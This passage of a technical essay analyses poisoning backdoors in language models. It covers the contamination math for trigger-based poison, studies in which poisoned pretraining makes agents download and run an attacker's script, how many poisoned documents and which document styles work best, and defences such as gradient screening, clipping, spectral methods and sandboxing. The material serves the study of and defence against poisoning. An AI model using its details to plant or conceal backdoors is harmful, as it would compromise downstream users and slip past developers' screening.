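This formula is Bayes' rule applied to Huber's mixture; Souly and colleagues do not derive it. As P(A) approaches zero, the first term in the denominator vanishes and the rate approaches 1. In the table, ε = 0.0000016 is the share of poisoned documents, all of which are assumed to contain the trigger.

| Clean documents that contain the trigger | Contamination rate among documents with the trigger |
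|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.16 percent |
| 1 in 1 million | 62 percent |
| 1 in 1 billion | 99.9 percent |
| None | 100 percent |

Once the contamination rate within A exceeds one half, it is past the breakdown point, and no method can identify the clean behaviour in A from the data alone. Behaviour in A has little effect on the population risk, because inputs in A have a weight of only P(A). A model with a perfect backdoor can have the lowest possible population risk, so a robust method can fully meet its guarantee and still leave the backdoor in place.

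The formula also suggests that the constant count should fail as the corpus grows if some clean text contains the trigger. If no clean text contains it, adding more clean text leaves the rate in A at 100 percent. But if one clean document in a million contains the trigger, a corpus of 100 million documents has 100 clean uses, and 250 poisoned documents make up 71 percent of the total in A. In a corpus of 10 billion documents, the same 250 make up 2.4 percent, and the attacker would need 100 times as many to restore the original share. Souly and colleagues used triggers that ordinary text is unlikely to contain, so their experiments don't test this prediction.

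### Harder behaviour takes more poison

Teaching a model to produce gibberish is easy, and Souly and colleagues left open whether more complex behaviour needs more examples. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) accepts that their result makes poisoning more plausible but argues that it does not prove 250 documents could teach a much larger model to steal data.

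A backdoor that makes a hidden call to an external tool seems to need many more poisoned examples. *SilentCall* (2026) reports 161 fine-tuning runs with such a backdoor on a model with 4 billion parameters. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples reached the 90 percent success rate that counted as installed, even where those examples made up almost half the data. Installation became common at about 1,000. Extra clean data did not prevent it, which agrees with Souly and colleagues, although the largest clean set was only four times the size of the smallest. The clean data did keep the backdoor hidden. When there was at least as much clean data as poison, 31 of the 36 models with a working backdoor showed the behaviour on at most 2 percent of prompts without the trigger.

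Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, pretrained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, then used clean data to train each one as an agent that runs commands on a computer. The backdoor made the agent download and run an attacker's script. They counted an attack on a prompt as successful if at least one of 32 attempts produced the malicious command.

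With 0.1 percent of the training data poisoned and an ordinary-looking file path as the trigger, the attack succeeded on 13 percent of prompts for the smallest model, 52 percent for the middle one and 93 percent for the largest. Documents that stated the rule as a fact, in the style of a manual or a change log, worked far better than sample conversations, which reached only 3 percent on the largest model. With a rare string as the trigger, the attack succeeded on about 10 percent of prompts for the largest model.

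Hu and colleagues then reduced the poison for the rare string to 2,500 documents, and the success rate fell to 1.4 percent. Souly and colleagues needed only a tenth as many documents, though the total length was similar, at about 500,000 tokens. A run with 20 times as much poison reached only 0.8 percent, so figures this low are mostly noise from single runs. Since every model trained on the same amount of text, the experiment can't separate the effect of the number of poisoned documents from the effect of their share of the training data.

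The two pretraining studies also differ on whether a backdoor survives later training. Hu and colleagues' backdoors survived three stages of it. Souly and colleagues' language-switching backdoor almost disappeared from Pythia, but their follow-up training taught the model to answer German questions in English, and a developer who doesn't know what the attacker planted couldn't target the backdoor so directly.

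### What robust gradients would cost

One gradient of a model with 13 billion parameters takes up 26 gigabytes at two bytes per number. Souly and colleagues continued Pythia's training in batches of 1,024 sequences. At that batch size, storing a separate gradient for each sequence would take about 27 terabytes at every training step of the 13-billion-parameter model. Ordinary training avoids this because it requires only the sum of the gradients.

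The amount of data required is a bigger problem than memory. The filter's guarantee needs on the order of d/ε gradients, or 8 × 10¹⁵ here, which is about 30,000 times the number of tokens in the training data. A low effective dimension would reduce this number, but a single batch would still contain too little evidence of poisoning. A Pythia batch covers about 2 million tokens, so if 250 poisoned documents are spread over 260 billion tokens, one appears about every 500 batches. A batch would therefore usually contain at most one poisoned document, which a robust average could not reliably distinguish from the other unusual documents common in web text.

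Screening the data once, with a small part of each gradient, is much cheaper. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *GradSentry*, use only the gradient of the output layer, the last layer of the model, which turns its internal state into a prediction for the next token. This gradient is a matrix, of which they keep an eighth of the rows and an eighth of the columns. They compute its 16 largest singular values, divide each by their sum to get shares p₁ to p₁₆, and score the example by

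−(p₁ log p₁ + … + p₁₆ log p₁₆)/log 16.

The score is near 0 if one direction dominates the gradient and equals 1 if all 16 are equally strong. Zhao and colleagues argue that a poisoned example has to teach the model both the normal task and the link to the trigger, which spreads its gradient over more directions. Unlike Sever, the method scores each example separately, so the outliers don't have to be a minority.

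Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on four question-answering datasets, using four kinds of trigger and poisoning 10 percent of the data. The method caught every poisoned example in all 16 combinations, and the backdoor never worked afterwards, but on one dataset nearly half of the deleted examples were clean. The method also caught all the poison at contamination rates from 1 to 90 percent, though even 1 percent is about 6,000 times the rate in Souly and colleagues' largest model. The method normally sets its cutoff in the valley between two peaks in the scores. With so little poison, there would be no visible second peak, and the method would have to use a preset cutoff. Zhao and colleagues say that its use in pretraining needs further study.

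### What clipping guarantees

Most large training runs already use gradient clipping, which shortens the average gradient of a batch whenever it is longer than some limit c. This guarantees that no plain gradient step is longer than ηc, so a single bad batch can't move the model far. But clipping doesn't correct the gradient's direction. In the first example of corruption, one outlier moved the average gradient from −2 to about 9,998. Clipping at 1 turns this into +1, which still has the wrong sign.

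Clipping each example's gradient to a maximum length c *before* averaging is a robust method. Outliers with a share ε then contribute at most εc to the average, however long their gradients were. Clipping the gradients one at a time and adding each to a running sum saves memory but slows training. Choosing c is difficult. If the clean gradients vary equally in all d directions, their typical length is σ√d, and a much smaller c would shorten nearly all of them and could bias their average. With c = σ√d, the contamination error can reach εσ√d, which is about 0.18σ for 13 billion parameters, or roughly 140 times the filter's 0.0013σ.

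With per-example clipping at norm c, learning rate η and batches of m examples, k poisoned examples can move the parameters by at most kηc/m in total, leaving aside their effect on later gradients. Adding clean data doesn't change this limit. But a backdoor may need only a small change in a direction that the gradients from clean data don't oppose, and an attacker can compensate for clipping by publishing more poisoned pages.

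### Looking for poison in learned features

A neural network turns each input into a list of a few thousand numbers, called features, before it produces an output. Robust statistics applies just as well to these lists, which are far shorter than gradients. *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (2018) applied this idea to image classifiers. As *SCRUB-FL* (2026) describes the method, a defender trains a model, collects the features of all examples with the same label, and finds the direction in which they vary most. Poisoned examples share a trigger, so their features tend to align, and the defender flags the examples whose features lie far out along this direction.

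The direction of largest variance may be unrelated to the poison. Suppose clean features have variance 100 along one axis and 1 along another, and 1 percent of the examples are poisoned and lie 5 units out on the second axis. They raise its variance only to 1.24, so a search along the direction of largest variance uses the first axis and misses them. *SPECTRE* (Hayase, Kong and colleagues, 2021) first estimates the clean mean and covariance robustly, then rescales the data so that the clean variance is about 1 in every direction, which leaves the second axis with the largest variance, at about 1.24.

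The rescaling has to use a *robust* estimate of the covariance, because an ordinary estimate would include the poison's contribution and shrink the second axis from 1.24 to 1 as well. *Towards a Defense Against Federated Backdoor Attacks Under Continuous Training* (2022) makes the general point that ordinary rescaling gives every direction the same variance, so a search for the direction of largest variance finds the poison only by chance.

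Later tests had mixed results. *Backdoor Attacks Against Dataset Distillation* (2023) found that SPECTRE detected its attack on some image datasets but couldn't separate poisoned from clean examples on CIFAR-10. For models of computer code, *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) reports that spectral signatures perform around 40 percent better on average with settings other than the usual ones. The best source of features depended on the kind of trigger, which a defender wouldn't know in advance.

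Pretraining is a much harder setting for these methods because web text has no labels dividing it into classes. If 260 billion tokens are treated as 127 million sequences, each with 4,096 roughly Gaussian features rescaled so that the clean variance is 1, chance alone would raise the largest variance in any direction by about 0.011. If a share of 0.0000016 of the sequences were poisoned, their features would have to lie more than 80 standard deviations from the mean to add that much variance. The poison would be obvious among the documents that contain the trigger, but a defender who could pick out those documents would already know the trigger.

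### Fine-tuning and pretraining

The case for screening is strongest in fine-tuning. Screening 100,000 examples takes between half an hour and an hour and a half at the 20 to 50 milliseconds per example that Zhao and colleagues report. The examples often belong to one narrow task, so outliers are easier to define, and a person can read the ones the filter flags. The main reservation is that 90 poisoned examples in 100,000 can be enough for a backdoor, and Zhao and colleagues tested no share that small.

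At the same speed, filtering 127 million pretraining sequences would take one machine between one and two and a half months, and many machines could share the work. This weakens the objection that filtering takes too much computing time, although long documents would take longer than Zhao and colleagues' short questions. Mistakenly deleting 0.1 percent of the clean text would do little harm on average, but the filter might remove the only texts on a rare subject.

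A filter must also catch nearly all of the poison, which is harder. If 100 documents are too few for the gibberish backdoor, a filter that catches 60 percent of the poison stops an attacker who publishes 250 documents, but it would have to catch 96 percent if the attacker published 2,500. Hu and colleagues say that their most effective documents read like ordinary technical prose and leave filters little to detect. That may be slightly too pessimistic, since these documents must all name the same web address and a filter could look for it, but legitimate addresses recur too.

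Anthropic considers poisoning "somewhat defense-favored", because the attacker has to commit to the poisoned text before the defender inspects the data and the trained model. This advantage depends on having the training data, which someone who downloads an open model usually lacks. They have to look for the backdoor's trigger in the model itself. *ToxScreen* (2026) provides about 800 backdoored models, with 1 to 70 billion parameters, for testing methods of finding triggers this way.

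For agents, Hu and colleagues consider it more practical to check actions before they run, for example by confining the agent to a sandbox or asking a person to confirm risky commands. These checks do not require finding the poisoned data or knowing the trigger, because the agent has to issue a harmful command before it can do damage.
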